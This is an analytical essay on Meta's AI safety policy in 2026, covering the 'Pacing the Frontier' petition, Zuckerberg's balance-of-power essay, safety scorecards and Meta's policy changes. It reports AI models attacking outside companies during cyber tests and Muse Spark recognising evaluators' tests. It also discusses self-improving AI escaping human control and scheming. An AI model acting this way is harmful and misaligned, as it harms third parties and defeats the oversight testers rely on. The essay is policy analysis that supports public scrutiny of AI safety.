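A year later, Zuckerberg made his argument in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He wrote that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, not whether it would exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Zuckerberg's article appeared on 28 July 2026, the same day that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor presented the two as opposing views, but the timing suggests that the article probably wasn't a reply to the petition.

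The petition's signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need more time, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. One such tool might let two countries check that neither was secretly training a much larger model. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

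akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 62 of them from Meta. The total reached 1,224 the next day, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison later gave it as 1,324. Almost half of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic. Meta's were few but senior. They included Dawn Song, its vice-president of AI research; Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist; and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Yue's position is one of the two that Meta's new framework puts in charge of decisions about dangerous models.

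Song is also a computer security professor at the University of California, Berkeley. The Decoder reported that she based her case on CyberGym and ExploitGym, two projects whose tests showed that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. She thought this could lead to massive cyberattacks without proper safeguards. She had also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, so her new signature isn't evidence that opinion inside Meta had shifted. But Meta had given a senior research job to someone who took that risk seriously.

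OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A leading company could gain from a slowdown that held back its rivals, so the endorsements deserve some suspicion. That motive doesn't explain why Meta's chief scientist also signed, since Meta was trying to catch up.

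Safety researchers disagreed about whether the petition went far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was decent by the standards of 2024 but still played down the danger. In response to its opening observation that a better future was "not guaranteed", Soares said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the vague wording, because it allowed people who disagreed about extinction but still wanted the option of slowing down to sign.

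### A Meta model breaks into another company

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Irregular, an independent firm, was evaluating the model's cyber abilities for Meta and had accidentally left it connected to the internet. The model exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems.

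OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident had the same cause as the one Anthropic had reported the week before, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular had made the mistake and had reason to play it down, but its account is plausible. If it is accurate, Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a hacking exercise with an open internet connection, without breaking out of a sandbox.

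Two days after the disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Zuckerberg questions whose answers would help show how worrying the incident was. She asked whether the model could have solved its task as designed, whether anyone had told it not to get round the rules, and what it appeared to be trying to achieve. She also asked for the full transcripts. It would be much less worrying if the model mistook the company for part of the exercise than if it knowingly attacked an outsider to complete its task.

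### The argument from balance of power

Zuckerberg set out his position on 10 August in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He told the journalist Heath that people needed an alternative to the common belief in Silicon Valley that the strongest models are too dangerous to share widely.

The essay starts from the fact that people want different things. Zuckerberg thinks it is a mistake to try to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, because any such system would have to favour some people's values over others'. Democracies handle conflicting interests by having people and institutions check one another, and he wants to do the same with AI.

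His first example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

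Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. He wants each agent to pursue its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than follow values chosen by a company. As an example of what he opposes, he describes a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

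Part of Zuckerberg's argument is persuasive. People disagree about how to live, and an AI loyal to one company or government could make a tyranny very hard to remove. Bengio had warned about concentrated power in 2019. Zuckerberg also asks why anyone who expects AI to make most people irrelevant would rush to build it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have never had an easy answer to that. But much of the safety community's worry is that engineers don't yet know how to make a very capable system reliably pursue anyone's goals, a problem that has to be solved before it matters whose values the system should have.

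The technology journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, made a similar complaint in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. He accused Zuckerberg of turning AI safety into a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. This fairly describes the emphasis of Zuckerberg's essay, and Zuckerberg told Axios in *Zuckerberg* that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. But in the essay he also includes AI itself among those who might gain too much power. To address that danger, he proposes having many agents, built by several companies and serving different people, that compete and check one another.

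### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

In cybersecurity, the balance-of-power argument probably works in the long run. Attackers and defenders with the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and attackers can't use flaws that defenders have already fixed. Zuckerberg expects this to end with AI proving that most of the world's code is secure.

Until then, if a hospital takes three months to install a repair, an attacker who gets the model on the day of release has three months to use the flaw. A better model can then find flaws that the last one missed, and those need repairs too. Muse Spark became much better at hacking between April and July, and slow defenders may never catch up while models improve at that rate.

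Zuckerberg partly concedes this in the essay. He proposes that companies give the government checkpoints (saved copies of a model still in training), along with engineers to help secure critical systems. This would give some defenders a head start, which is sensible, but it means he isn't relying on equal access alone. He opposes a fixed review period before release. In *Manifesto Destiny*, Frazier (2026) contrasts Zuckerberg's proposal with letting the federal government screen new models for up to a month.

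Zuckerberg's best evidence for wide access comes from Hugging Face. He told Heath in September that the company turned to an open model after a break-in in July because it couldn't get certain closed ones, according to the Chinese version of the interview in 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格谈Muse*. He added that far more than the top hundred institutions need protection. This is a good objection to giving the best defensive tools only to a few selected companies. But the intruder was an OpenAI agent that should have been in an isolated test environment, so the episode is also evidence that developers can't reliably contain their agents. The essay cites the episode but doesn't mention how the attack began or the break-in by Meta's own model.

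### Engineered pandemics

Like Zuckerberg's 2024 defence of Llama, the argument is weaker in biology, where countermeasures are slow. If everyone had a superintelligent biologist, one of these biologists could secretly design a pathogen, and the others would start on a treatment only after people fell ill.

Zuckerberg acknowledges that the same abilities could help people design drugs or weapons, and he wants AI companies to keep working to reduce the risk. He also wants governments to speed up the approval of new treatments and to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. These are good ideas whatever one thinks of open models. The anonymous blogger 1a3orn had made the point about materials in 2023.

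His argument from history is less convincing. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. But for most of that time, few people had the necessary skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, wasn't trying to make money. It had also tried to produce biological weapons and failed, partly because its members lacked the skill. A patient, expert AI assistant could remove that obstacle for another group.

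Zuckerberg said he would adjust the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Newton objected that this leaves out any harm that people can't learn from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. This is the essay's most serious gap, because the first harmful example could kill millions of people before anyone adjusts the strategy. LeCun's case for correcting mistakes as they appear had the same gap.

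The essay also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people discuss with their agents. This would protect users from surveillance, one of the dangers of centralised AI. But Meta had relied partly on monitoring to reduce Muse Spark's biological risk. In private mode Meta would have to depend more on the model's refusals, or find a way to detect misuse without seeing the conversations.

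### Systems that nobody controls

Agents can keep one another in check on people's behalf only if they serve the people who use them. Zuckerberg argues that people won't give an agent access to their email and money unless they trust it. He concludes that companies will have solved alignment by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents.

This argument confuses being trusted with being trustworthy. Users would switch from an agent that booked the wrong flight, but they couldn't easily tell if an agent behaved well only because it had too little power to gain from behaving badly. Expert testers can be misled too, since Muse Spark often recognised their tests. Years of good service would therefore be weak evidence of what such an agent would do with much more power.

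Billions of agents would also be less independent than billions of people, because most would be copies of a few models. If one model had a hidden flaw, every copy would have it. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will build models with different values, which would help. But in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all attacked outside organisations during tests. The same testing error explains two of these cases, so the three aren't independent evidence of bad intent. Still, they suggest that rival companies' models can fail in similar ways, and that one company's model won't necessarily restrain another's.

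A balance between AI systems might still leave people with little power. Courts and elections work partly because the people involved have roughly similar abilities and need one another's cooperation. If AI agents did most of the work and negotiated mainly with each other, they could keep one another in check while their owners lost influence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter and faster than people. He wanted governments to arrange a pause and to favour AI tools that people can control.

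Newton used the television series *House of the Dragon* as an example. In the series, one dynasty rules by force while it has nearly all the dragons, and a ruinous civil war follows when the dynasty splits and both sides have them. The story isn't evidence about AI, but it is a useful reminder that a balance of power can also end in war.

#### Self-improving AI

Zuckerberg is unusually frank about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly uses its new abilities to improve itself further. He worries that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. This threatens the balance he relies on, because a system with 1% of the world's computing power could then do slightly more work than everyone else combined (100 units to their 99).

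Zuckerberg proposes that companies devote the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals and use the rest to stay competitive in self-improvement. By his own figures, this may not be enough. If companies gave 90% to people and 10% to self-improving systems, the 10% would be worth 1,000 units against 90. The balance would survive only if people's agents quickly received the same improvements, or if several self-improving systems restrained one another. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy innovations within months, which supports the first possibility. But a self-improving AI, which he describes as by definition pursuing its own goals, might not share its discoveries.

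Zuckerberg doesn't consider this inherently harmful as long as people keep more power overall. He thinks companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a system gives any sign of harmful behaviour, but he doesn't describe how competing companies would do that. Two weeks earlier, his chief scientist had signed a petition asking governments to help work that out in advance.

### Supporters of openness who doubted Meta

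Some people who agreed with Zuckerberg about open AI did not trust him to deliver it. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open systems is important for protecting things like voting systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open. His objection applies Zuckerberg's own principle to Meta, since an assistant that knows the plans, health and finances of billions of people would give its maker a great deal of power.

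Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the essay's challenge to the leading companies but doubted that Meta would follow through. Facebook began letting users vote on some policies in 2009 but later dropped the scheme. He thought the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review content decisions, had also largely fallen short. Frazier noted that fewer than 3% of American households paid for AI tools, and that investors were investing heavily in agents that automate jobs, although Zuckerberg expected invention to matter more. He advised supporters of open AI not to rely on Meta alone.

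Zuckerberg was defending wide access more than open weights. He told Heath that a profit-making company could keep some of its advanced technology private, and that getting AI into ordinary people's hands mattered more than open source. A company can give people AI through an app, and many safety researchers would object to that much less than to releasing the weights.

### Why he rejected a coordinated slowdown

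Pressure for a slowdown grew in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Days before Zuckerberg responded, Amodei proposed a three-step safety plan that included a slowdown agreed between companies and countries, and Altman and Musk supported it.

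Zuckerberg's main geopolitical argument, made in the August essay, was that a lead of even two months is extremely valuable and that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. This is a strong objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China, which the essay doesn't discuss. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the petition, thought an agreement between those two countries would be enough to start with. Zuckerberg also acknowledges that if American companies gained a lead of more than a few months, taking more time might produce safer solutions.

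Zuckerberg's argument is mostly about delaying releases, while the petition was about the pace of automated AI research. Companies could slow the development of new models and still give everyone access to the existing ones. According to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei said in September that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value the technology could provide even if progress froze. Amodei's company sells that technology, so he had an interest in saying this, but the distinction between developing new models and giving people access to existing ones is sound.

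On 15 September Zuckerberg added that coordination was unnecessary. He wrote on X that every company had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and faced "significant liability" if its models caused harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that people wouldn't want agents that ignored their instructions, and said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for safety reasons without asking its rivals to do the same. He also thought companies should use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards self-improving AI.

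Customers punish faults they can see, but the organisation that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into had no part in the test and couldn't protect itself by choosing a different assistant. Liability helps in cases like that because the victim can sue. It works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than that.

The argument for coordination in Zuckerberg's own essay is better than the argument against it in his post. In August he wrote that any company that doesn't let its AI use a substantial amount of computing power to improve itself will fall behind. That is the competitive pressure that the petition described. If he is right, even a company that would prefer to be careful has a reason to continue until its rivals agree to stop.

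He rejected a coordinated slowdown again in October, in an interview with the Financial Times about Muse Wonder. He played down warnings about loss of control, promised more investment and said that Meta's model development would probably start to feel much faster (凤凰网, *Meta发布Muse Wonder模型 扎克伯格称已追上AI前沿竞争对手 OpenAI和Anthropic*, 2026). He also said that Meta had caught up with the frontier. Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that this made his refusal more important, because a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link. A year earlier, the other companies could have slowed down without Meta for some time before it overtook them.

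## What did critics do to press Meta, and what did Meta change?

Critics protested outside one of Meta's offices, graded its safety work on public scorecards and sent it a questionnaire. Meta eventually answered the questionnaire, which is the only change that certainly depended on the critics. In 2026 Meta made several larger changes that critics had wanted, such as adding loss of control to the risks covered by its safety policy and giving a board committee power over its release standards. New laws, competition and new managers explain most of those changes at least as well as the criticism does. Meta also resumed publishing the weights of large models, the practice that had provoked the protest.

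The effect of criticism is clearer in another dispute. In July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator that could use pictures from public Instagram accounts. People objected, and Meta withdrew that feature less than a week after the launch, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amid Criticism, Meta Reins in New AI Tool* (2026). The cause is fairly clear because the complaint was specific and the reversal was quick. It is harder to identify for Meta's changes on catastrophic risk, which came years after the first complaints, when the company also faced several other pressures.

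### The protest in San Francisco

Holly Elmore, who had worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, led the protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday". In a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" and asked the company to stop "irreversible proliferation" before it released more advanced ones. They also made a website that quoted Zuckerberg playing down the risks of open release.

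The demand concerned future models because nobody could withdraw Llama 2, which Meta had released two months earlier. Elmore argued that publishing weights would become more dangerous as models became more powerful. That forecast was reasonable, but the evidence available in 2023 didn't support calling Meta's existing models fundamentally unsafe.

DailyAI gave no figure for turnout and no reply from Meta. It compared Meta's open releases to a live grenade, but ended its article by doubting that a select few should control the technology, which was Meta's own best argument. The following July, Meta published the weights of its largest Llama model and a letter from Zuckerberg defending openness. The protest may have made more people aware of the issue, but there is no sign that it affected any decision at Meta.

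### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, launched the website AI Lab Watch in spring 2024. He ran it alone and without funding. He listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks, gave each a weight, and scored the leading companies using public evidence. One supporter hoped the site would help people decide which companies to press.

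Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, announced in May 2025 that he had redone the scorecard from scratch. That July, Meta scored 5% on AI Lab Watch (2025). Google DeepMind scored 21% and OpenAI 17%, while xAI and Microsoft scored 3% each. The marks for Meta and for Anthropic, the leader, were:

| Category | Weight | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | 27% | 1% | 44% |
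| Preventing scheming (an AI feigning obedience to gain power) | 21% | 2% | 3% |
| Supporting safety research | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0% | 35% |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **5%** | **27%** |

The overall score is the weighted sum of the marks. For Meta this is 0.27 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.14 × 28, or about 4.6%, and safety research accounted for 3.9 of those 4.6 points. Stein-Perlman was measuring companies against a demanding standard, on which Anthropic scored 27%, so Meta's 5% doesn't mean that it did a twentieth of what was normal in the industry.

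Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had criticised the first version soon after its launch. His organisation had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk and co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI, but he thought that Stein-Perlman was penalising companies for open-sourcing their models when it wasn't clear that this was bad. The site also wrongly described Meta as releasing all its weights. Meta had held back many image and video models because of deepfakes, so Hendrycks concluded that it did weigh costs against benefits.

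Hendrycks also thought the site overlooked Meta's safety work. The company had people working on chemical, biological and cyber risks, and he pointed to two papers from the previous month. Meta had published dozens of other papers that it called alignment research. Hendrycks considered these closer to ordinary work on making models more capable, but said they weren't very different from research the safety community gave other companies credit for.

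He thought the scoring focused too much on AI systems escaping control, at the expense of risks such as engineered pandemics. He wrote that the site, as it stood, was too quirky to create social pressure because it reflected the outlook of one part of the community.

Stein-Perlman called the comments very helpful, though he disagreed with some of their factual claims. When another reader took up the point about openness, he admitted the criteria were flawed. He agreed that a company with a credible plan for restricting dangerous models shouldn't lose marks for releasing a harmless one, and that parts of his site contradicted this. But he didn't think correcting the site would change any company's score.

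The July 2025 marks suggest that he was right about this, at least for the rebuilt version. The two categories least suited to open models are misuse, which covered only models accessed through a company's servers, and security, which covered protecting weights and code from theft. Leaving out both and scaling up the remaining category weights raises Meta's score from 4.6% to about 6% and OpenAI's from 17% to about 22%. Meta did badly mainly because it scored almost nothing for assessing risks and sharing information about them, which a company can do whether or not it publishes its models' weights.

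Hendrycks was probably right about social pressure. Meta doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the site. Stein-Perlman had doubts about the scores too. He told readers that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, although he defended the scores as much better than nothing. In September 2025 he stopped maintaining the site, but said he might return to it or hand it to someone else.

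### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* had more of what Hendrycks thought AI Lab Watch lacked, because the institute was well known, recruited outside experts as graders and attracted wide press coverage. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and emailed each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

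Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute put the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score.

| Edition | Companies graded | Meta's grade | Meta's position |
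|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | F | Last |
| July 2025 | 7 | D (1.06) | 5th |
| December 2025 | 8 | D | 6th |
| July 2026 | 9 | D+ (1.32) | 4th |

Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported the first result, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the July 2025 score. In July 2026, only Meta's grade had risen since the previous edition. Meta climbed two places, partly because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, received lower grades than before.

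Meta's clearest response to the index was to start answering its survey. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the survey for the December 2025 edition. Meta did answer the next survey, which the institute sent out on 20 April 2026. The critics had a direct effect here, because there would have been no survey without them.

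This is a small gain, though, and Meta may have had other reasons to answer. It had published a new safety policy less than two weeks before the survey arrived, so it had better answers to give than in 2025. Answering also helped its grade directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who had debated LeCun in Toronto in 2023, claimed a wider effect. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' participation showed they cared. He may know of such discussions, but he has an interest in believing that the index works. Participation also hadn't grown since December. Five of eight companies answered then and five of nine in 2026, because xAI dropped out when Meta joined.

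#### How fair the grades were

Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them was Stuart Russell, LeCun's opponent in the 2019 debate. The index is therefore a good guide to what worried experts think of Meta, but not a neutral measure of how safe the company's models are. Its grades also aren't fully independent of the other scorecards. The institute took its safety-policy indicators from SaferAI and used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, though its reviewers did their own scoring.

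Mistral, the French developer that came last in 2026, made a complaint similar to Hendrycks's, telling Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users can build in the safety controls their situation requires. One indicator does measure whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard to do if the company publishes the weights. But xAI also failed, and Krishan (2026) described it as a closed lab in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*.

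The timing of the 2026 edition may have helped Meta in this respect. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, when Meta's newest model was closed, two months before the company returned to open weights. The next edition should give a better idea of how much the reviewers mark Meta down for openness.

#### What the reviewers wanted from Meta

Meta's best mark in 2026 was a C- for its safety policy, which the institute praised for identifying risks in detail. Meta also received credit for paying outsiders who find flaws relevant to catastrophic risk. It got an F for existential safety. The reviewers counted the new provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts, but judged those attempts "entirely inadequate".

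Sabina Nong, who led the institute's collection of evidence, also told Krishan that Meta and Google DeepMind had "voided" their commitments to pause development unilaterally. This overstates Meta's change. Meta no longer has to pause automatically after a critical finding, but it must still reduce the risk before development continues.

The Future of Life Institute advised Meta that, for its next grade, it should set measurable thresholds, create a way to audit its compliance with its own policy, and protect whistleblowers better. A month later Zuckerberg announced audits by a board committee.

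### What Meta changed in 2026

Besides answering the survey, Meta made five changes in 2026 that critics could welcome. The evidence about their causes is mostly circumstantial:

| Change | Date | Most likely cause | Part played by critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark released without its weights | April | Competition and a new AI strategy | Probably little |
| Loss of control added to the safety policy | April | Law, and more capable models | Probably some, through the law and new staff |
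| Tests by outside organisations | From April | Law and rivals' practice | Possible |
| Muse agent held back | Launched in September | Safety, by Zuckerberg's account | Unknown |
| Board committee on release standards | August | Unknown | Possible |

#### Why Muse Spark was closed

Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, as the protesters had wanted it to do with its models in 2023, but it had strong commercial reasons to do so. It had just rebuilt its AI organisation after the Llama models fell behind. It had also bought a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit Alexandr Wang. Constantin put the cost of the stake at $14 billion and noted that Zuckerberg had committed hundreds of billions to infrastructure. Spending that much gave Meta a reason to sell access to its best model instead of letting rivals run it for free.

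Competition alone doesn't explain Meta's change, because a company that is behind can also use free downloads to win developers over. Muse Spark was behind by Meta's own figures, scoring 52 on one index of abilities, compared with 57 for the leaders. Fortune reported that it got 89.5% on a test of PhD-level reasoning, while its three main rivals scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. Llama had also started out behind, and Meta gave it away. By 2026, the management and the amount of money at stake had changed.

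Safety alone could have been reason enough to keep the first model closed, because Meta couldn't have enforced some of its safeguards against biological misuse once people had downloaded the model. But six months later, Meta published the weights of a successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Either Meta had solved the problem by then, or safety had not been its main reason.

In August, Zuckerberg gave an organisational explanation, saying that Meta would resume some open releases now that its new AI division was up and running. Axios noted that it had reported this plan in April. If Meta intended from the start to return to open weights, the closed release was a pause in its old policy rather than a concession. Nothing in the public record connects the closed release to the protest or the scorecards.

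#### Loss of control and outside testing

Meta attributed the new section on loss of control to progress in AI. It wrote that as models became more advanced, it would test how they behaved with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them worked. This explanation is plausible because Meta was about to build agents that could act for their users, and the danger was less pressing for the products it had in 2025.

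The law better explains the timing. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety policies as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Five competitors with different managers and critics are more likely to have been responding to the same deadlines than to have changed their minds separately. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also made it hard for the companies to leave loss of control out of their policies.

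But the law only partly explains what Meta wrote. A short passage on loss of control would probably have met the company's obligations, but Meta went into much more detail, using ideas from the safety community's research. It was more likely to adopt these ideas once LeCun had lost influence and people who took the danger seriously, such as Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk, held senior posts.

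If safety researchers' arguments persuaded people like Yue, who then helped change Meta from inside, critics deserve some credit for the result, and their writing mattered more than their protest. There is no public account of how Meta drafted the policy, so it's unclear how much of it came from new staff and how much from lawyers.

The policy also introduced public safety reports, which Meta said would describe its test results, the reasons for its decisions and where its evaluations fell short. Meta gave outside testers, such as Apollo Research and Irregular, a visible role. Less than a year earlier, AI Lab Watch had given Meta 1% and 0% on the two subjects the reports cover.

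That match is some evidence that critics influenced Meta, but other companies had been publishing similar reports for years, and Irregular also worked for Anthropic. Meta's new division also had reason to copy its rivals, since it wanted customers and recruits to take it as seriously as them. Critics may have helped make outside testing normal by grading companies on it, but that would be an effect on the industry more than on Meta in particular.

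#### The delayed agent

Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026. Zuckerberg wrote on X that month that the company had delayed it for safety reasons. He was then arguing that companies could be trusted to slow down without coordination, so he had an interest in describing the delay as a safety decision rather than ordinary trouble finishing a product.

Meta did have safety problems to fix. The first Muse Spark had often taken harmful actions when tested as an agent, and version 1.1 had hacked another company. An agent with access to people's email and money could harm paying customers in ways they would sue over. Zuckerberg mentioned liability in the same post and gave critics no credit. Meta would have had good reasons to wait even if nobody had worried about extinction.

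#### The board committee

On 10 August Zuckerberg announced that a new, independent committee of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases met them. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, considered this a meaningful check but noted that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him decide who sits on the board. Heath thought the real test would be whether the committee could stop a release when commercial pressure was greatest.

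The April policy leaves the decision on each release to Wang or the director of alignment and risk, not to the committee that approves the criteria and audits compliance. The committee can still constrain them by setting strict criteria in advance, and an audit could embarrass them afterwards. But a critical audit would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

This change most resembles what critics had asked for. SaferAI had criticised the lack of audits and independent oversight across the industry, and the Future of Life Institute recommended audits to Meta in July, about a month before the announcement. Someone at Meta may have read the recommendation and acted on it, particularly as the company had just started to answer the institute's survey.

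But Meta had disclosed the hacking incident only five days before the announcement. Zuckerberg also told Heath that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models", and that he wanted people to understand his values before those models arrived. He had been writing the essay for a month or two, so he may have decided on the committee before the July index or the disclosure of the hacking incident. The dates don't show which of these explanations is right.

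### What Meta did not change

Protesters in 2023 had asked Meta to stop publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models, but by late 2026 it was publishing weights again. In August it released those of the small Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 September that Meta still planned to do this, but had not decided whether to release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3.

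Meta kept its promise on 15 October, about nine weeks after making it, by releasing the model as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model Meta had promised. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, and Meta advertised that it could run on two linked Apple desktop computers. The licence lets many developers use it for free but includes some commercial terms.

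Until then, Meta had opened only its small Muse model, but its practice is now better described as opening older models than as opening small ones. When Meta published the weights of version 1.2, it had already released two stronger models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and had not committed to opening either.

This delay helps safety somewhat, because Meta can watch how people use a model on its own servers before it gives up control. Moderate critics favour a similar head start for defenders. But Meta didn't present the delay as a safety measure, and selling the newest model while giving away an older one also makes commercial sense. European law probably had little influence on the choice. Constantin noted that the AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

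Meta said that it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the model met the release thresholds in its policy. It also called the model the most capable open one from the United States, which does not rule out Chinese models that are as good or better. If such models exist, releasing Muse Spark Open adds little risk.

Meta's timing is easier to criticise. It published detailed results in a document accompanying the model but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon", so people could download the weights before outsiders could read the complete case for releasing them. Meta had also been late with its report on the first Muse Spark in April, but it could have withdrawn that model if someone had found a serious problem in the report, whereas it could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

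On the day of Muse Spark Open's release, Meta and PyTorch also offered developers tools for retraining it. These tools could also help someone remove the extra safety training.

#### Joint commitments

Meta has also continued to avoid some commitments that its rivals accept. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta still has to comply with the act in other ways. The Future of Life Institute treats signing as one of its indicators, so the refusal probably lowered Meta's score.

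In November 2026 Meta was absent again when six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Google didn't sign either. Meta already used outside testers, so its absence is weak evidence that it tests its models badly. The absence fits better with Zuckerberg's rejection, two months earlier, of a coordinated slowdown.

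#### Dissent inside the company

The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Current and former employees are best placed to know whether critics influenced the safety policy or the board committee, but some may not feel free to say, which makes it harder to find out why Meta changed course.

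## Why did Meta give so little ground?

Meta gave so little ground mainly because its critics asked for things that would have cost it money or slowed it down, and nobody could impose a comparable penalty if it refused. Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company, so critics had to persuade or pressure him. He and LeCun also doubted the danger, and there is good reason to think they meant it. Meta did yield to pressure when reporters and prosecutors exposed how its chatbots could treat children.

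### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), so he would win a vote even if every other shareholder opposed him. He owns only about one in seven of the company's shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each, compared with one for ordinary shares.

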